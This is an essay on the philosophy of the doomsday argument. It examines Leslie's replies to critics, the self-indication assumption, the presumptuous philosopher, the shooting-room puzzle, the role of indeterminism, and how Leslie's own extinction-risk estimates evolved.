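Leslie answered Dieks in *Doomsday revisited* (1992), which *The Philosophical Quarterly* printed directly after Dieks's paper. In his *Mind* article that year, he argued that being born is not like winning an ordinary lottery. The people in a lottery exist whether or not they have tickets, so having a ticket may suggest that the organisers handed out many. But before birth, Leslie wrote, we were not "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied".

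*Re: Doomsday Example* (Bostrom 1998), a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, includes a related reply from Leslie that Hanson had quoted. Leslie said that Dieks would obviously be wrong if he meant only that more observers give one more opportunities to be an observer instead of an unconscious collection of atoms. A calculation about what observers should expect to observe should not include things that observe nothing.

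These are fair replies to anyone who imagines souls waiting for bodies or thinks they might have been a rock, but Dieks's objection assumes only that a particular person is more likely to exist if more people exist. Bostrom points out in the same exchange that one can restrict the reference class to observers and still accept the self-indication assumption. Leslie also cannot set our existence aside merely because we already know about it, since we already know our birth ranks too.

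Leslie's book contains a better reply, which concerns the self-indication assumption itself. The astrophysicist Leonid Marochnik had proposed that planets, and therefore observers, occur only in a narrow band of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose the band contains one star in a hundred, and you at first think this theory and a rival theory, on which planets are common everywhere, are equally likely. You then discover that the Sun lies in the band. Leslie thought this should count strongly in favour of Marochnik's theory, since under the rival theory the chance of this was only 1 in 100.

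Under the self-indication assumption, however, Marochnik's theory starts with odds of 100 to one against it because it implies so few observers. The discovery only brings the odds back to even, so the theory is no more probable than before observers were counted, even though its prediction succeeded. Leslie took this to show that the assumption is wrong.

Olum replies that the discovery makes Marochnik's theory much more probable, but that its probability was low to begin with. He compares the case to a universe with equal numbers of two kinds of galaxy, one with planets everywhere and the other with planets only in the band. Each kind then contains half of all the planets in the band, so we could not infer from being in the band which kind of galaxy ours was. He admits that it is "quite counterintuitive" to apply the same reasoning to rival theories.

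Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, defends Olum's result with an analogy. Finding a certain kind of fish in a nearby acidic lake does not tell us whether it lives only in acidic lakes or in all lakes. To find out, we would have to check a lake that isn't acidic. But this reasoning assumes that we chose the lake first. If someone picks one of these fish at random from the whole region and it comes from an acidic lake, that favours the theory that they live only in acidic lakes. Leslie would say that we are like the fish picked at random, so the analogy does not settle the disagreement.

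Neal, a statistician, gives a more telling example in which about a dozen beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star. The beings in the Sun would take the existence of humans as evidence against Marochnik's theory, because on that theory few stars have inhabited planets. Learning that the Sun lies in the band would bring them back to even odds. If we shared all our evidence with them, it would be strange for us to favour the theory by 100 to one while they gave it even odds. Leslie could restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings in the same reference class. But the star-beings would then have to start by favouring Marochnik's theory by about 100 to one, only because they do not live on a planet.

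### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main case against the self-indication assumption also comes from cosmology. *Doomsday rings twice* describes physicists who have narrowed the theories of everything down to two. On the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the second, a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far is evenly balanced, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times as likely.

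The philosopher would hardly change their mind if the experiment favoured the smaller universe. Even if the experiment had only a one in a million chance of giving the wrong answer, the odds would still be about a million to one in favour of the larger universe. It is very hard to believe that anyone could know so much about physics just from existing.

Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning if the two theories are equally likely before we count observers. If there were many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, it would be right to expect to be in a large one, and he sees no reason to treat possible universes differently. But he suggests we might give a theory a lower prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it implies, which would cancel the advantage the larger universe gets from its extra observers. Similarly, if a stranger asks for a dollar today and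 promises ten million tomorrow, you will probably refuse, which suggests that you trust promises less as they get bigger.

However, a similar penalty on larger human populations would bring the doomsday argument back, because the self-indication assumption would only undo the penalty, and the birth rank would then shift the odds towards Doom Soon as before. Olum therefore needs a reason to penalise large universes but not long human histories. One possible reason is the distinction that *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* draws between rival theories and chance outcomes within one theory.

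Monton (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tried to show that the philosopher's confidence was mistaken even under the self-indication assumption. The philosopher lives in some region of space and time, and both theories must give the same number of observers in that region. On the larger theory, a random observer is a trillion times less likely to be there, which cancels the advantage that the assumption gives that theory. Bostrom objects that everybody lives in some region, so everybody would have this reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their evidence.

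Monton's reply could also revive the doomsday argument, because if your location has already cancelled the effect of your existence, your birth rank seems able to shift the odds again. *Doomsday rings twice* argues that it can't. If someone occupies your place in history on either hypothesis, you must come before everyone who would exist only under Doom Deferred, and your exact birth rank adds nothing relevant to this.

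Leslie's position also leads to presumptuous conclusions. In one of Neal's examples, you think there will be at most a trillion humans, but that Jupiter may be home to ten thousand trillion intelligent beings. If you reason as a random member of all intelligent observers, without the self-indication assumption, then being human counts against the existence of the Jupiter-beings by 10,000 to one, even if you have never looked at Jupiter.

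### Neal's way of avoiding both assumptions

Neal proposes replacing the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions with one rule, which is to take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but only as the fact that somebody with those memories exists. The probability of a hypothesis then depends on how likely it makes the existence of such a person.

Your memories include what you know about your birth rank. Someone born trillions of births later could not have those memories, so the extra people under Doom Deferred make it neither more nor less likely that someone with your memories exists. Neal's rule therefore leaves the 5% unchanged, without first lowering it to 0.005%. The rule needs no reference class, and it answers Leslie's complaint about immaterial souls because it doesn't require anyone to be waiting for a body.

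The rule also avoids some of the stranger implications of the self-indication assumption. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> bacteria for every human on Earth, so counting observers alone would enormously favor the theory that bacteria are intelligent. Under Neal's rule the theory gains nothing, because intelligent bacteria would not make a human with your memories more likely.

But Neal's rule does not fully avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem. Neal imagines someone who calculates the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy using Newton's theory of gravity and gets a thousand, then repeats the calculation with Einstein's and gets a billion. After allowing for possible mistakes, they think the two figures equally likely. Under Neal's rule, the billion then becomes a million times more likely than the thousand, before anyone has checked the calculation. Neal concedes that such certainty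 seems presumptuous. He thinks that large shifts in probability may be justified when theories differ in how densely observers are spread, but draws no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe.

The rule also requires a universe small enough that exact copies of your memories are unlikely to occur elsewhere. Neal puts the number of possible sets of human memories at around 10 to the power of 30 billion, so a finite universe would have to be unimaginably large to violate this condition. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories might be certain to exist on either hypothesis, and Neal accepts that this case would need further argument.

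## Does the argument survive if the future is not yet settled, and what risk did Leslie arrive at?

An urn holds a definite number of balls before anyone draws one, but the number of humans who will ever live may not be settled yet. If indeterminism is true, the present state of the world does not fix the future, so there may be no truth today about whether humanity ends in 2150 or spreads across the galaxy.

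Leslie discussed this difficulty in *The End of the World*, in passages that McCutcheon quotes in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*. Leslie wrote that there is always a firm fact about how many names an urn contains, and that the doomsday argument needs a similar fact about humanity "in order to run smoothly". He rejected the objections about souls and random sampling, but he thought this one had force. Bostrom reported in 1996 that Leslie thought indeterminism greatly weakened the conclusion, and that quantum physics made indeterminism plausible.

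### The shooting room

Leslie's best-known puzzle on the subject is the shooting room. One person enters a room, and someone throws two fair dice. If they show double six, the person dies and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves safely and ten people enter, then a hundred, then a thousand, with a new throw for each group. The supply of people is unlimited. The puzzle is how likely you are to die if you find yourself in the room.

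Based on the dice alone, a person in the room has a 1 in 36 chance of dying, or about 3%. But double six is certain to come up eventually, and the group in the room at that point is much larger than all the earlier groups together. If it comes up on the fourth throw, 1,000 of the 1,111 people who entered will die. Whenever the game stops, at least 90% of those who ever entered die, so someone who regards themselves as a random member of that total should expect to die. The groups resemble a growing human population, in which the last generations would make up a large share of everyone who ever lived.

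Leslie thought it mattered whether the outcome of the dice roll was already settled. If it is undetermined and you know the dice are fair, his treatment of a similar case implies that your chance of dying is exactly 1 in 36. If it is settled, which group will die is already a fact, like the contents of an urn, and his reasoning about urns would favour a 90% chance of dying.

Eckhardt, who denied that birth ranks are random, defended the figure of 1 in 36 without this distinction. In 1997 he replaced the shootings with $100 bets that the dice would not show double six. The organisers can truthfully announce beforehand that at least 90% of players will lose, yet each player has a very good bet. Eckhardt argued that you should not think of yourself as a typical player before the throw, because you then have only about a 3% chance of joining the losing majority.

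*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* objects that Eckhardt seems willing to accept a 90% probability of having lost once the game is over. If all the players met after the last throw, before learning who lost, and each thought it 90% likely that they had lost, they could have predicted this change of mind before they bet. It is hard to see why a player should stay at 3% before betting, knowing that better information will later raise the probability to 90%.

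Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock tried to reconcile the two figures in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999). They credit Richard Johns with the idea of limiting the number of rounds. Suppose there are at most ten groups, and the tenth would contain a billion people. There is a 75% chance that double six never comes up and nobody dies. In games where people die, at least 90% of the entrants die, but games without deaths involve far more people on average. Over many repetitions, exactly one entrant in 36 dies.

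For the unlimited game, Bartha and Hitchcock imagine that everyone who might enter has a place in a queue, and ask how likely you think you are to have each place. Ordinary probabilities must add up to one, so you cannot give the same probability to infinitely many places. So you cannot treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the people who entered for every possible length of the game. For example, suppose you began by thinking it equally likely that you were in the first, second or third group. If the third proves to be the last, you should put your chance of having died at one in three, not 90%. If the game went on longer, you should put it at zero. Averaged over all the ways the game could go, given that you enter, your chance of dying is exactly 1 in 36.

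This removes the predictable change of mind, but *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* finds another problem. People with the same information should assign the same probabilities. If each of 1,000 people in the queue thinks it 1% likely that they are first, each should pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if they are first. Together they would spend $10 to win at most $1.

Bartha and Hitchcock also consider non-standard probabilities, which do allow every place to be equally likely. The chance of dying is then 1 in 36 given only that you enter, and 90% given also that the game ends. But the chance of the game ever ending, given that you enter, is then only 5 in 162, or about 3%, even though an endless series of throws is certain to include a double six. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* adds that the same method gives you a 1 in 360 chance of being in the group just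 before the fatal one. The chance calculated from the dice is 35/36 × 1/36, or about 1 in 37, so the paradox reappears one round earlier.

The same paper attributes the paradox to the infinite expected number of players, which arises because each group is ten times larger than the last and the game nearly always continues. If players survived only on a double six, the expected number would be about 1.38 and the paradox would disappear. This diagnosis seems right, and it makes the puzzle much less relevant to humanity if the supply of people is limited. In a game with a limited supply of players, each player's chance of dying is the known 1 in 36, even though most players die in every game that ends fatally.

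### Two rooms and a pair of dice

Another story in Leslie's book is closer to our situation. You are in a room with as many people as will have been born before 2150. A second room could hold 90,000 times as many. God will throw two dice. If they land on double six, which stands for Doom Soon, the second room will stay empty. Otherwise, God will create enough people to fill it.

Double six has a prior probability of 1 in 36. If it comes up, everybody is in the small room, and if it doesn't, only one person in 90,001 is. For someone in the small room, the urn calculation would therefore raise the probability of double six to about 99.96%. But Leslie said that if you know the dice are fair and their fall is radically undetermined, being in the small room gives you no evidence about how they will land, so the probability remains exactly 1 in 36.

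This is a large concession. In Olum's example of the ten people or the thousand, Leslie kept to 99% even though the coin was fair. He must have treated the dice differently because the coin had already landed, whereas it is not yet settled whether the dice will show double six.

McCutcheon agrees with Leslie about the dice but thinks his reason is wrong. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that its initial state fixes every later event, including the throw, but that the initial state was itself a matter of chance. Double six still had a 1 in 36 chance. If God repeated the experiment many times, only one small room in 36 would have no second room beside it, whether the chance lay in the throw or in the universe's initial state. On this view, knowing the true chance defeats the argument, even in a deterministic world.

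Leslie also told a version of the story in which you have strong reasons to suspect that the dice are loaded. He thought that being in the small room then does suggest that they land double six. He considered this a better model of our position, because we can't be sure of humanity's exact chance of surviving for a given period. So he concluded that indeterminism weakens the doomsday argument but doesn't destroy it.

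Leslie did not put numbers on this, but McCutcheon's method shows how it could work. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dice are loaded to land double six every time, and that otherwise they are fair. If they are fair, the second room nearly always fills, and on average only about one person in 87,500 would be in a small room, whereas everyone would be if the dice are loaded. Finding yourself in the small room therefore favours loaded dice by about 87,500 to one, and the probability of double six rises from about 3% to about 99%.

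How far this suspicion can raise your estimate depends on how heavily you think the dice might be loaded. If you are sure that the loading could not raise the chance of double six above 1 in 10, your posterior probability of double six cannot exceed 10%, however many people the second room could hold. Similarly, your birth rank can make you more confident in the gloomiest theory you already take seriously, but it cannot raise your estimate of the risk above the level that theory implies.

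McCutcheon attributes this kind of reasoning to Carter. It concerns general theories rather than single outcomes, and Leslie sometimes used it too. Replying to Dieks in 1992, he suggested that being bitten by a dog is evidence that the dog habitually bites. The bite is evidence about the dog's tendency, much as a double six is evidence that dice are loaded.

Take McCutcheon's example of 200 billion or 200 trillion humans again. If species like ours have a chance *x* of ending at the smaller total, the probability of an early birth rank is 1 ÷ (1,000 − 999*x*). One multiplies the prior for each value of *x* by this figure and rescales. With an average prior of 50% for the smaller total, the answer still depends on what one thought about *x*:

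| What one believes about the chance of Doom Soon | Posterior probability of Doom Soon |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 50% |
| It is probably near 50% | 66% |
| Every value is equally likely | 86% |
| It is probably near 0% or 100% | 95–97% |
| It is exactly 0% or 100%, with equal probability | 99.9% |

The urn calculation is the last row, where the outcome is already settled and we just don't know what it is. McCutcheon suspects that Carter would have favoured something like the row above it, because Carter, when discussing how long intelligent life takes to evolve, set aside the intermediate case as much less plausible than the extremes. But this is an inference from another subject, and we can't work out how to think about wars and plagues from Carter's view of evolution.

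The same method gives very different results for someone who starts with a 5% risk. If they know that the chance is exactly 5%, their estimate stays at 5%. If they think the chance could be anything from 0% to 10%, their estimate rises only to 5.1%. If they are 95% sure that an early end is impossible and 5% sure that it is inevitable, their estimate rises to 98%. Leslie's appeal to our uncertainty is therefore incomplete, because the result depends less on how uncertain we are than on whether we give serious weight to theories on which an early end is almost inevitable.

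### Leslie's estimate

In his 1996 article *The end is nigh*, Leslie wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and that the doomsday argument had led him to raise it to 40%. He never adopted an estimate close to 98%. He based the original 5% on the dangers of nuclear and biological war, loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming, pollution and environmental collapse, new diseases, supernovae, comets and asteroids, high-energy physics experiments, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, and computers that might fail catastrophically or replace humans altogether.

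The book, published the following month, gave a slightly more hopeful estimate. In his review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes the book's chance of surviving the next five centuries as "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30% risk. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports Leslie's private explanation that he had again started from 5%, and that the result was no higher than 30% because he believed the universe may well be significantly indeterministic.

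Converting these figures into odds shows how much weight he gave to birth rank:

| Change in the probability of Doom Soon | Strength of evidence implied |
|---|---|
| 5% to 30% (the book) | about 8 to 1 |
| 5% to 40% (the 1996 article) | about 13 to 1 |
| 5% to 98% (the simple calculation) | 1,000 to 1 |

The article does not explain how Leslie arrived at 40%. Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* reports more dramatic examples from Leslie's book, where he calculates that the argument could raise a 1% risk to 50% or even 99%. Those increases would take evidence favouring doom by about 100 to 1 and nearly 10,000 to 1, respectively. The calculations show what the argument could do in favourable conditions, but they are a poor guide to what Leslie himself believed.

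The starting figure of 5% was also rough. Leslie called it a "guesstimate", though not one pulled out of thin air. Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed the separate dangers at length without combining their probabilities, and had simply told readers what he felt inclined to say. Actuaries routinely combine several risks of death into a single life expectancy. The complaint is fair, but actuaries work from death records, and no such records exist for human extinction.

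Precautions change the result by lowering this prior risk. If people cut it from 5% to 1%, evidence of 13 to 1 would give a posterior of about 11% instead of 40%. The argument is therefore no reason for fatalism, and Leslie did not treat it as one. *Doomsday rings twice* notes that he thought humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting many more millennia if it survived the next century and a half. In *'Doom soon' scenarios* (Leslie 2002), he also supported enforced caution over physics experiments at energies beyond those that cosmic rays had shown to be safe.

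### The later papers

Leslie's later estimates are harder to compare with his earlier ones because "doom soon" came to mean doom before humanity had done much to colonise the galaxy. In the 2002 article, he put the chance of humanity surviving for millions of years at about 80% before counting birth rank. After counting it, he thought "doom soon" quite probable. Raising the probability of doom from 20% to more than 50% takes evidence favouring doom by only slightly more than 4 to 1. He thought biological warfare was the most likely cause.

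In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) held that the doomsday argument, even when weakened to allow for indeterminism, should make people more reluctant to expect a very long future. He still thought that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

Leslie had recently defended the possibility of an infinitely long afterlife when he wrote *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008). This gave him a personal reason to want the doomsday argument weakened, since anyone with such a future would now be extraordinarily early in it. He suggested that arguments of this kind may be unable to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in an indeterministic world, and may fail entirely for an infinite sequence of experiences. He had been less cautious in his book, where he said that the argument would keep considerable force even in an indeterministic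 world.

In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) narrowed his claim. He accepted that how to apply Carter's principle was controversial, but thought we could safely conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". He added that we should work to make them as high as possible. The word "safely" is difficult to reconcile with his own example of the fair dice. If we had good reason to think that the chance of colonisation was undetermined and close to 90%, living early in human history would not lower it. The conclusion is safe only if we cannot rule out theories on which colonisation is very unlikely.

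### Can a birth rank overrule the astronomers?

The philosopher Robert Northcott presses this point with a case where the ordinary evidence is very good. Astronomers discover a large asteroid that will reach Earth in a few days. Using well-established science, they calculate a 50% chance of a collision, which would kill everyone and which nobody can prevent. Northcott argues that if the doomsday argument changes the 50% figure, it contradicts the astronomers for no good reason, and if it doesn't, it is irrelevant.

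Northcott assumes that the argument would lower the asteroid's 50% chance of hitting Earth, because it implies that humanity will last much longer than a few days. Leslie's calculation would raise it, since a collision would keep the total number of humans as small as possible. If a miss meant that a thousand times as many people would live, the 50% would become 99.9%. This correction doesn't help Leslie, because 99.9% is just as hard to believe. Northcott also imagines a second asteroid approaching Mars, with the same evidence about its path. It would be very odd to give the two asteroids different chances of hitting their targets just because humans live on only one of the planets.

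In another version, a single quantum event with a 50% chance decides whether Earth survives. Northcott says that a defender of the doomsday argument would have to contradict a law of nature. Leslie can answer this because the event is like a throw of fair, undetermined dice, and he agreed that we can't use birth rank to predict such throws. The asteroid case is harder for him. The asteroid's path may already be settled, with the 50% reflecting only imprecise measurements, so he cannot appeal to indeterminism. He would do better to accept McCutcheon's view that a well-founded chance defeats the argument whether or not the world is deterministic.

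Northcott goes further and argues that birth rank should not change even an uncertain estimate. If ten tosses of a coin give us our best estimate of its bias, he says, it is no more reasonable to depart from that estimate than if we had tossed it a hundred times. That is true as long as we have no other evidence, but new evidence should move an estimate based on ten tosses more than one based on a hundred. The two sides disagree about whether birth rank is such evidence, so the coin analogy does not resolve their dispute.

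Northcott's objection doesn't apply if one uses the doomsday argument to set one's probabilities before looking at any evidence about the dangers. Leslie recommended looking at the evidence first. Northcott admits that the order makes no difference to the numbers, so it is hard to see why it should decide whether the reasoning is legitimate. His more serious point is that everything we have since learned about evolution, mass extinctions, asteroids and war may have swamped the effect of birth rank. He concedes that this is difficult to prove or disprove. It is more plausible for asteroids, which have left a long record of impacts, than for nanotechnology or engineered diseases, which have no comparable record and made up part of Leslie's 5%.
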